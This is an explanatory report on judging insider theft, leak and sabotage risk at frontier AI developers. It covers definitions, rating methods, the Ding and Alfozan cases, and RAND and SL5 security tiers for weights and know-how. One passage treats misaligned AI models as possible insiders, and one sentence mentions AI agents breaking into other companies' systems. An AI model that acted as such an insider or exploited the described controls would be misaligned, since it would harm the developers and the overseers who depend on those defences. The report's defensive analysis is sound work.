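# Assessing the risk of insider theft, leaks and sabotage at frontier AI developers

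## What an insider is and what an assessment rates

Insider risk assessment means judging whether people with legitimate access to an organisation could use that access to harm it, and how serious the harm would be. Governments developed the practice to protect classified information, and private companies later adopted it. Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models, now have their own reasons to use it. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Developers also hold algorithmic insights, the unpublished know-how about training models found in code, documents and researchers' heads. And they rely on sound training runs and safety tests, which insiders are well placed to sabotage.

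Insider risk combines how likely an insider is to cause harm with how great the harm would be. Ten contented engineers whom nobody has reason to doubt may be a larger risk than an angry receptionist if each engineer can copy the model weights and the receptionist has access to nothing of value.

Managing the risk from an organisation's own people is usually called personnel security. Its methods for judging that risk have long been in use, but *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes the field as immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security, with many practices that rest on limited evidence. Paul Martin once headed the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.

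### Two definitions of an insider

The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) gave federal departments direction on building insider threat programmes. The US government defines an insider threat as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States". The US standards agency, NIST, reproduces this definition in its glossary entry *insider threat*. It is too focused on national security for an AI company, but *Insider Threat Mitigation* quotes a version that fits an AI developer without adjustment. That version comes from the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), the federal body that supports these programmes, and covers harm to the insider's own organisation, which can include theft of proprietary information and technology.

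According to *Defining Insider Threats* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American companies and public bodies on security, an insider is any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This covers every employee, as well as contractors, vendors and the person who repairs the air conditioning, and nearly all insiders are harmless. It also covers former employees, who matter at an AI developer because a researcher who resigned last month still knows its algorithmic insights.

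Martin and Mercer reserve the word "insider" for "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". An organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, and an insider betrays that trust by exploiting the access or intending to.

Suppose an engineer leaves a laptop with research plans on a train. CISA counts this as an unintentional insider threat, and separates negligence (she knew the rule about laptops and ignored it) from accident (she followed the rules and was unlucky). In Martin and Mercer's terms, it is hard to say that she betrayed anything, because she exploited nothing and meant no harm. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their January 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, is worded even more narrowly. It describes an insider as exploiting access "for unauthorised purposes", and losing a laptop serves no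 purpose. Yet their later article does not completely exclude careless staff. Its list of ways in which insiders differ starts with intentionality, which ranges from deliberate to unwitting. Someone whom an outsider tricks into opening a door could therefore count, so the disagreement with CISA's definition is over plain mishaps.

The definition from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US industry association, covers people who wittingly or unwittingly committed acts "in contravention of law or policy" that caused or might cause harm (INSA, 2015). Under this definition, the engineer counts if company rules forbade taking the laptop out, but not if they allowed it.

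Any count of insider incidents depends on the definition used. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) cites industry research in which 77% of organisations had lost data through insiders within 18 months. Unless the researchers separated accidents from theft, that figure is weak evidence of how often employees steal. The access-based definition is more useful for assessment, because an assessor has to start with everyone who could do harm and cannot know in advance who will. Under this definition, insiders who intend harm are called malicious insiders.

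### Theft, leaks, sabotage and whistleblowing

Theft at an AI developer usually means copying. For example, an engineer might copy the weights of an unreleased model to a drive and take them to a competitor or a foreign government. The company still has its own copy, but it can't be sure of getting the other one back. CISA's definition of intellectual property theft applies even if the idea came from the thief, so it covers a scientist who invents a training method on the company's time and takes the unpublished details to a rival.

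A leak is a deliberate disclosure to people who have no right to the information. An employee who sends a reporter the company's research plans for next year has leaked them. The official American usage is narrower. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo mainly from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes a government training centre's definition of leaks as "deliberate disclosures of classified information to the media", and distinguishes them from accidental "spills". An AI company's plans are seldom classified, so the company has to protect them through confidentiality agreements and trade secret law instead. Theft and leaking can overlap, as when someone copies model weights and posts them on the internet.

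Sabotage is deliberate damage, usually hidden, to a model, its training, its safety tests or the systems around them. CISA's examples include deleting code and ignoring maintenance procedures, and its definition of virtual sabotage refers to disrupting or stopping normal business operations. But the characteristic case at an AI developer may not disrupt operations. An engineer tampers with a training run so that the finished model has a flaw, the run completes on schedule, and the company releases the model. The harm comes later, when it may be hard to trace to anyone.

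Whistleblowing can look exactly like a leak to a security team, since in both cases an employee passes internal documents to an outsider without permission. Protected whistleblowing differs in that the law shields the employee from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing or danger, provided the report goes to the right recipient in the right way. Guidance from NITTF (2018) requires federal insider threat programmes to comply with whistleblower protections. That guidance does not bind an AI company, whose duties come from whatever employment and whistleblower law applies to it.

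Suppose an employee learns that her company released a model without running a safety test it had promised to run, and she sends the relevant documents to a regulator with authority over the matter. If the law protects that report, it is not a leak, even if a company rule forbids talking to outsiders. But INSA's definition covers acts against "law or policy", so a security team that applied it literally could log a protected report as an insider incident because company policy forbids it. A company that adopts such wording needs to add an exception for legally protected reports.

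Now suppose she sends the same documents to a newspaper. Her motive and the embarrassment to the company are the same, but this is a leak unless some law protects it. Legal protection tends to be narrower for going to the press than for going to an official body, and may depend on the country and on whether she tried official channels first. A report to the regulator may also be unprotected if the agency has no authority over AI safety, or if she includes source code unrelated to the missed test.

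The line therefore depends on the recipient, the content and the law, and an assessor cannot draw it by judging her character. An assessor who treats criticism of the company's safety practices as a warning sign will flag the woman who went to the regulator, the one who went to the newspaper, and every colleague who only raised the matter in a meeting.

### A person, a post or a model

Detectives traditionally ask whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity. Insider risk assessors can ask the same about a harmful act that has not happened. Means are the skills and tools the act requires, such as knowing how to move a very large file or how a training pipeline works. Motive is a reason to do it. Opportunity is access and a chance to act before anyone intervenes.

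Motive is the hardest part of rating a person. A company can look up an engineer's abilities and access, which depend largely on her job, but not what she wants. CISA mentions motives such as personal gain and the wish to "get even" after a missed promotion, a withheld bonus or a dismissal. Martin and Mercer think the insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, and that sort of motive may leave no trace in a personnel file. They also note that most known insiders turned harmful after they joined, so a favourable rating at hiring goes out of date.

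An assessor can also rate a job or a defence instead of an individual. The assessor assumes that whoever holds the job is hostile and asks whether they could succeed, considering only means and opportunity. This includes which files they could reach, whether copying the weights requires a second person's approval, and how soon someone would notice. RAND's security levels are an example of this approach, because they grade a developer's defences by how capable an attacker they could stop. The approach casts suspicion on nobody, and it deals better with careless staff, who have access but no motive to detect. However, a company cannot use it to work out which of the people in a job to worry about.

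A security programme can assess both assets and individual insiders. CISA revised its guide to reducing insider threats on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The guide's features of a good programme, as listed in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, include identifying the most valuable assets and evaluating the risk that individual insiders pose.

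The remaining object of assessment is an AI model that works inside the organisation with its own access. Martin and Mercer replace "person" with "entity" in their definition of an insider, but Pistillo and colleagues observe that most official definitions still refer to a person. According to SecureWorld, the revised CISA guide covers the use of AI to deceive employees but not AI systems as insiders. For a model, propensity takes the place of motive, meaning how readily the model takes harmful actions when it is able to. A developer can put the same model through a staged temptation thousands of times, which no employer can do with an engineer. For the purposes of assessment, Pistillo and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the risks from models and from people "functionally indistinguishable". The test results still need careful interpretation because, as the memo acknowledges, a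 model that misbehaves in a contrived test will not necessarily do so at work.

### Four ways to reach a rating

Assessors have four main ways of turning the facts about a person into a rating, and an invented case shows how they differ. Reed is a research engineer who has worked at an AI developer for four years and has read access to the weights of its newest model. In March the company passed him over for promotion, and he sent his manager two angry messages. In May he downloaded about five times as many internal documents as in a normal month. A colleague says Reed had lunch with a recruiter from a rival company. Reed has no disciplinary record.

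With unaided judgement, an assessor reads the file and forms a view. One assessor remembers an engineer who left with a drive full of documents after a quarrel much like Reed's, and rates his risk as high. Another has managed researchers for years, knows that recruiters take all of them to lunch, and rates his risk as low. Either could be right. The method's strength is that assessors can consider any detail, including one that isn't on any list. But neither can show how much weight they gave each fact, so their disagreement is hard to settle.

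A checklist total removes that freedom. Suppose the company's list has ten yes-or-no items worth one point each. Reed gets a point each for access to a critical asset, a recent setback at work, an expressed grievance, unusual downloads and contact with a competitor. His total is five, and the company treats four to six points as medium risk. Anyone who applies the list should arrive at about the same total. But the method is crude, because the setback and the grievance are arguably one event counted twice, lunch with a recruiter counts as much as access to the weights, and someone has to decide where to set the cut-offs.

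Structured professional judgement uses the same ten factors but does not add them up. The method comes from forensic psychology, where clinicians use it to judge the risk of violence. The assessor rates each factor as absent, partly present or present, and considers what it means in this case. She finds that Reed's downloads began on the day his team took over another group's code, and that his manager had told him to read it. She gives the lunch little weight, but the grievance is real and nobody has dealt with it. She rates his risk as low to moderate, writes down why, and recommends that someone talk to him about the promotion. She could also have rated his risk as high because of a single factor, for instance if he had offered documents to the recruiter.

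A statistical model combines the facts by a formula, as a checklist does, but takes the weight of each fact from past records of which employees caused harm and which did not. It might give Reed a 3 in 1,000 chance of stealing something within a year, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the average employee. That would make him three times as likely to steal, but 997 out of 1,000 people like him would still steal nothing that year. A company needs many recorded cases to estimate the weights, and a single AI developer is unlikely to have enough. It would have to borrow weights from another setting or ask experts to guess them, and a model with guessed weights is in effect a checklist.

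Martin and Mercer also mention user and entity behaviour analytics, software that companies use to detect unusual or rule-breaking behaviour on their networks. Such a tool might well flag Reed's downloads in May, which were unusual because his manager gave him a lot to read. But a formula that measures only how far someone departs from normal use contains no information about who went on to do harm.

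### Reliability and validity

Reed has now received ratings of high, low, medium, low to moderate, and 3 in 1,000. Asking which method is better involves two separate questions about each method.

Reliability is how far assessors agree when they rate the same file separately. If nine out of ten assessors rate Reed's file medium, the method is fairly reliable, at least on this file. Validity is how well the ratings correspond to what they are meant to measure, which here is actual harm by insiders. A method has some validity if the people it rates high go on to steal, leak or sabotage more often than the people it rates low.

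A method can be reliable without being valid. If ten assessors all add a point for every employee born on a Tuesday, they will agree perfectly, but their scores will not measure risk. But low reliability limits validity, because when assessors rate the same file very differently, most of them must be wrong and their individual ratings cannot be very accurate. Martin and Mercer write that practitioners are "still struggling to identify valid and reliable diagnostic predictors" of insider risk in people, so neither property can be taken for granted.

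Reliability is also much easier to study than validity, because a researcher needs only some files and some assessors. To study validity, someone has to find out who did harm, and capable insiders hide it. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations tend to mistake an absence of evidence for an absence of risk. The company's own response makes validity even harder to study. If it rates Reed high and takes away his access to the weights, and he then steals nothing, nobody can tell whether the rating was wrong or the precaution worked.

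## Known and alleged insider cases at AI companies

Few insider cases at AI companies have become public, and most are still accusations. The clearest is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing trade secrets. In the most prominent recent case, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of hiding a recorder in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial.

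### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the job gave him access to confidential information about Google's supercomputing data centres, where the company trains large AI models. Prosecutors said he made his first upload to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, and he continued for about a year. The material covered Google's custom chips, a network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The jury's findings did not include model weights. A competitor could use what Ding took to build the machines that train a large AI model, but not to run one of Google's models.

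Press reports give different figures for how much he took because the figures come from different stages of the case. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports more than 500 files in the original allegation, more than 1,000 unique files in a later indictment, and more than 2,000 pages in the evidence at trial.

Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors alleged that he did not tell Google about either company, as Mint reported in *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. They also alleged that he had an intern use his Google badge several times while Ding was in China, to make it look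 as if he was at the office.

According to the March 2024 indictment, Google noticed Ding uploading more files in early December 2023 and questioned him. He said that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one. Trial evidence showed that he had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after Google had questioned him.

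The first indictment contained four counts of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced it with an indictment containing seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts.

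The jury convicted the former Google engineer on 29 January 2026. Reports give two dates for the verdict because the U.S. Department of Justice announced it twice. San Francisco prosecutors issued the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* on 29 January and wrote that the jury had convicted him "today". The department's Washington office published much the same text on 30 January, with "yesterday" instead.

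On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions, half of his total (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that the evidence could not show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, during the months of the uploads, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The jury had heard that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China catch up in computing power, but he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads.

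On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

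The August ruling changes the motive a researcher would record for Ding. In February, it would have been theft for a foreign state, which is the kind of insider threat that worries Martin and Mercer most. Only the convictions for stealing trade secrets remain, and Ding's pitches to investors suggest that he wanted to use the secrets to build a business.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

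Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident. OpenAI hired him in July 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Prosecutors have charged him with a single offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

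On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in a room that only executives and their assistants could book. Prosecutors believe it had been there for about two days. It is unclear why the team looked behind the television. Tom's Guide, in *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, attributes the find to a security sweep, but the Los Angeles Times's detailed description of the criminal complaint does not mention one.

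OpenAI said that it used its own AI models to study the device and identify the employee who had planted it. The room had no camera, so the company installed one. According to the complaint, it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. On 5 October, security staff found a second recorder elsewhere in the office, in a bag that also held his wallet and ID, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October.

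The company announced that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This is reassuring about the weights, but executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and a competitor could learn a good deal from recordings of those conversations.

Prosecutors describe several pieces of evidence from the weeks before the device was found. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He allegedly asked a productivity tool where OpenAI's leaders held their meetings. Someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to build and hide a recorder. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer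 Alfozan in custody*, Fortune reported that he also asked an internal tool about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the Saudi state's AI company.

After the arrest, prosecutors added that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. According to their filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both. He had also bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. On 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered him held because he might flee.

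Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, replied that the trip had been booked in advance and that Alfozan had a US citizenship interview on 6 November. Pernik called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked the public not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality.

The case for espionage weakened in November, when prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. At the same hearing prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI, and found trade secret material on his computer. Parker's statement is compatible with the earlier concession,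 because an engineer may hold trade secrets for his work. Alfozan's new lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

The recordings may also mean that detection took longer than two days. Prosecutors date the OpenAI recordings to "throughout September", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. If the prosecutors are right, someone was recording meetings for weeks before the security team found anything, and the two-day figure applies only to the device behind the television.

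### Claims between companies

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. According to xAI's complaint, Li sold about $7 million of company stock, accepted a job at OpenAI, and copied confidential files about the Grok chatbot shortly before he resigned in July. xAI said it discovered the copying a little over two weeks later, during a routine review of security logs. These allegations come from a civil suit, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

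Apple has sued OpenAI and former Apple employees over trade secrets that OpenAI allegedly received. OpenAI has denied the claims and argues that Apple failed to show that its former employees stole anything confidential, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*. If OpenAI is right, there was no malicious insider. Engineers who change jobs take their experience with them, and a court may have to decide which parts of it belonged to their old employer. Until the basic facts are settled, an assessor can learn little from the case about warning signs.

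### What exposed the insiders

The other three cases allow a rough comparison. For Alfozan and Li, the entries are allegations.

| Case | Traces before discovery | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Uploads in network logs, two undeclared companies, an intern using his badge | His appearance at an investor conference, then a search of old logs | About 19 months from the first upload |
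| Alfozan, OpenAI | Questions to internal tools, repeated presence near the room, a role at a Saudi venture capital firm | Security staff found the device | About two days for that device, possibly weeks for the recording |
| Li, xAI | A large stock sale, a job offer from a rival | A review of security logs | A little over two weeks |

At OpenAI and xAI, staff found a device or a record of copied files and traced it to a person. At Google, Ding's conduct as the head of a would-be competitor prompted the search. There is no public report that an indicator list or a worried colleague exposed any of the three cases.

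The earlier signs look more telling in hindsight than they were at the time. Any new employee might ask about meeting rooms, so Alfozan's alleged questions look suspicious only alongside the hidden recorder. His role at the venture capital firm was public, and many engineers in Silicon Valley advise start-ups. The alleged recruitment messages were on WhatsApp and the chatbot account was associated with his wife, so OpenAI would have had little chance of seeing either before the arrest.

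Ding's case is different because Google had a good chance to catch him three weeks earlier. Its investigator already knew about a suspicious upload, and a search of Ding's older activity would have turned up a year of similar ones without anyone having to judge his character or motives. A rule requiring employees to declare outside business interests would probably have applied too late. The first upload came in May 2022 and the talks with Rongshu took place around June, so he may have had nothing to declare when the theft began.

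The known cases don't show that indicators are less effective than logs and searches, because even a very successful indicator programme would be missing from the list. If a manager settles an engineer's grievance and he never steals anything, no newspaper reports it.

### No established case of sabotage

There is no established public case of an employee sabotaging a frontier AI model. The closest case is from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, which announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large AI models. The July 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems are a separate matter because no employee carried them out.

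The absence of known cases is weak evidence that sabotage is rare. A thief has to copy something out of the company, which may leave a record, but tampering with a training run may leave only a model that performs a little worse than expected, and that has many innocent explanations.

### What case reports cannot show

Insiders who get caught may differ from those who don't, so the known cases may not be representative. Ding promoted his company at an investor conference, and Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in a bag with his own ID. More careful insiders may have gone undetected. A company may also prefer to dismiss a thief quietly, because customers and investors would learn from a lawsuit that its security had failed.

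Case reports also lack any count of innocent staff who showed the same signs. Suppose three of four known thieves had talked to a rival before they stole anything, and the company also has 2,000 honest engineers. The sign would be very useful if only 10 of those engineers had talked to a rival, but worthless if 1,500 had, because the rate would then be 75% in both groups. The case files would look the same either way. Indicator lists that experts draw up from case files therefore have a serious weakness, which only data on the rest of the workforce can fix.

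## How security standards rate jobs and defences against insiders

Security standards for AI developers rate defences and jobs without considering anyone's motives. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, grades a developer's defences. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, grades both defences and jobs.

### Attackers and security levels

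RAND sorts attackers by their skills and resources into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5) and defines a security level (SL) for each. A developer at SL3 can probably stop attackers in OC3 and below, but should not expect to stop those in OC4.

| Level | Class of attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on a low-priority job |
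| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | Operations that a top state can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A state's largest and most secret efforts |

Thiergart and colleagues illustrate the top class with an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

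Each level has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a developer would probably need. SL1 includes access logs and multi-factor authentication. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. RAND offers the lists as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance regime.

The levels cover only the theft of model weights. RAND chose weights partly because a thief who has them needs little more than computing power and the model's basic design to run the model without restrictions. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so copying it is hard to hide, and most staff don't need to read the whole file to do their work.

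### How the experts scored attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others came from government, the security industry or independent AI research. Only two specialised in insider threats.

The researchers listed 38 ways of attacking a developer. Some are technical, such as exploiting an unpatched software flaw. Others work through people, such as bribing or extorting an employee, or getting an agent hired. Most had a documented real-world example. For a few, the researchers relied on experts who said such attacks had happened but were not public, or who thought a new kind of attack was likely.

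The experts then helped score each attack from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. The score for bribery by OC3, for instance, is the estimated chance that a single operation by the most capable members of that class would succeed and bring them closer to the weights. The experts had to assume that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security. They also had to consider whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, so a low score can mean that an attack is difficult, unattractive or both.

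After the first round, the researchers showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The final scores are therefore what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, rather than averages of 32 votes. An expert who said nothing about bribery may have agreed with the score or had no view.

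The researchers used the scores to help decide which defences belong at which level. For example, if bribery scored 1 for OC2 and 3 for OC3 (invented figures), OC3 would be the weakest class for which bribery is feasible, because a method counts as feasible only if it scores above 1. Measures against bribery would then go into the SL3 benchmark. The researchers adjusted the lists after further consultation because some measures work only in combination.

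The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about attacks through people, physical break-ins and compromised suppliers. They also disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers. They agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that defending against them deserves considerable effort. The scores are still least reliable where an insider risk assessor most needs them, because experts who share a concern about insiders can disagree about how easily a given attacker could recruit one.

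The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND warned that they might be too low even then, since states' most advanced attacks seldom become public. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 report, expects AI models to make less well-resourced attackers increasingly capable. If he is right, OC3 attackers may now be able to carry out some attacks that once required OC4. A developer that uses the old scores should check them against recent attacks before deciding which defences it can do without.

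### Where insiders enter

The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could therefore fully meet the SL2 benchmark and still be an easy target for its own engineers.

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. They are in the same class as criminal hacking groups because defending against either takes a similar investment. The necessary measures overlap only partly, so the benchmark includes those for both. To protect the weights, a developer at SL3 reduces the number of people with access, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and makes staff work through software that is hard to copy weights from. It also monitors sensitive activity continuously, runs an insider threat programme, and pays an outside team to test what an insider could do.

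Some of these measures are relevant to the known cases. Continuous monitoring is meant to shorten delays like the one before Google searched its logs for Linwei Ding's uploads. SL3 also includes routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, such as the recorder found at OpenAI. But Ding took files about chips and data centres, and the recorder was in a conference room, so a developer that applied the strictest SL3 measures only around its weights might have missed both.

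The insider in OC3 is someone like a disgruntled employee, with an ordinary employee's means. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service can draw on that service's money, technical tools and patience, which places the operation in OC4 or OC5. SL3 is therefore not enough against insiders recruited and directed by a hostile state, whom Martin and Mercer consider the most dangerous. When a developer says its security covers insider threats, an assessor needs to find out which of these two kinds of insider it means.

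### Why know-how is harder to protect than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights. It defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker, and renames the 2024 levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5). The new levels add to the old ones because someone who obtains a model's weights can work out some of the methods that produced it.

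Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who stole several years of these improvements could avoid using most of the computing power otherwise needed to catch up.

The defences for model weights don't carry over to training methods. Suppose a company limits the connection out of its weight store to 100 kilobytes a second. Copying a one-terabyte model would take nearly four months, which gives the security team time to notice. Copying a two-page description of the best training method would take less than a second. An engineer could also memorise the description and repeat it to someone without using a computer.

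Insights are also scattered across the company, so it cannot lock them in one guarded store. A recorder hidden in a meeting room could be very effective for stealing insights, though it would be useless for stealing weights. The experts in the 2026 study rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. Getting a proud researcher to talk at a conference takes no special skill. The researcher may not realise that anything has gone wrong, so much of this risk comes from staff who mean no harm.

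The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing work and information so that few people know the whole of an important method. It begins at ISL2 and becomes stricter at each level. ISL3 adds formal classification of data and an insider threat programme. At ISL4 and ISL5, a developer would need isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

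Researchers get much of their work done by talking to each other, so protecting insights can slow them down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that security is likely to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, and they leave each organisation to decide what is worth protecting. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. A single security level for a whole company therefore means little unless the company says which asset it applies to.

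### Five tiers for staff

The *SL5 Standard* adds detail to SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. The SL5 Task Force, which publishes it, is a non-profit group whose technical work involves about 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The March 2026 version is a preliminary draft that concentrates on measures with long lead times, such as constructing buildings and setting up a vetting programme.

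It also covers more assets than the 2024 report. Besides the weights, its critical assets include AI research and software, the data that goes into models, and model outputs.

Under the standard, a company assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the job's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. This follows government practice. Federal regulations (eCFR) require US agencies to use the Position Designation System to set the sensitivity of national security jobs. An assessor considers how much damage the jobholder could do through misconduct, which determines how thoroughly that person is investigated.

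SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. The standard leaves the detailed criteria to a separate framework document, but it describes the consequences of each tier.

| Tier | What the employee agrees to | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Confidentiality and monitoring | Disclosure form, new screening every 18 months, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
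| SenL-2 | The same | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs | Disclosure form, closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel and following two-person approval rules | Adds interviews with the employee and with referees |
| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving | Interviews, new screening every 13 months, intensive monitoring of work on protected systems |

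The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire that applicants for a US security clearance fill in. Companies review the tier of each job every year and whenever its duties or access change significantly.

Red Zones are the hardened areas that contain the protected network and every place from which staff can use it. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be there at all times. When an operation on the weights needs two people's approval, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian.

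### Placing three jobs

An assessor might have to rate the jobs of an office manager, a researcher and an administrator of weight storage at the same company. Without the detailed criteria, the assessor has to infer what the middle tiers mean from the obligations attached to them.

The office manager orders furniture, books meeting rooms and has no access to models, so SenL-1 seems right. If she also issues door badges, assessors could disagree. One might treat the badge system as office administration and leave her at SenL-1. Another might treat it as security-critical infrastructure, because anyone who controls the badges can let an accomplice into the building, and put her at SenL-3. At SenL-3, she would have to report foreign contacts and get permission for a second job.

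The researcher can be Reed, the engineer with read access to his company's newest model. The tier depends only on the job, so his missed promotion and angry messages don't affect it. One assessor rates the job SenL-4 because Reed uses the weights but does not look after them. Another chooses SenL-5 because someone who can read all the weights may be able to copy them.

The second assessor could strengthen her case with the escort rule. If Reed's experiments run on the protected network, he has to work in a Red Zone, and at SenL-4 a SenL-5 colleague would have to stay with him all day. A company with 200 researchers in this position would be under pressure to move them all up to SenL-5, and would then have to vet and monitor them as intensively as the handful of custodians in that tier. The company could instead redesign the work. The standard would already stop Reed from writing code interactively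 next to the weights, and if he could do his research through a restricted interface, SenL-3 might be enough.

The administrator of weight storage seems to belong at SenL-5, but an assessor might put him at SenL-4 if he handles only encrypted files and other people hold the keys, because he could not run a stolen copy of the model. SenL-5 would then be reserved for the people with the keys. A more cautious assessor might keep him at SenL-5 because he could still pass the files to someone who steals the keys later.

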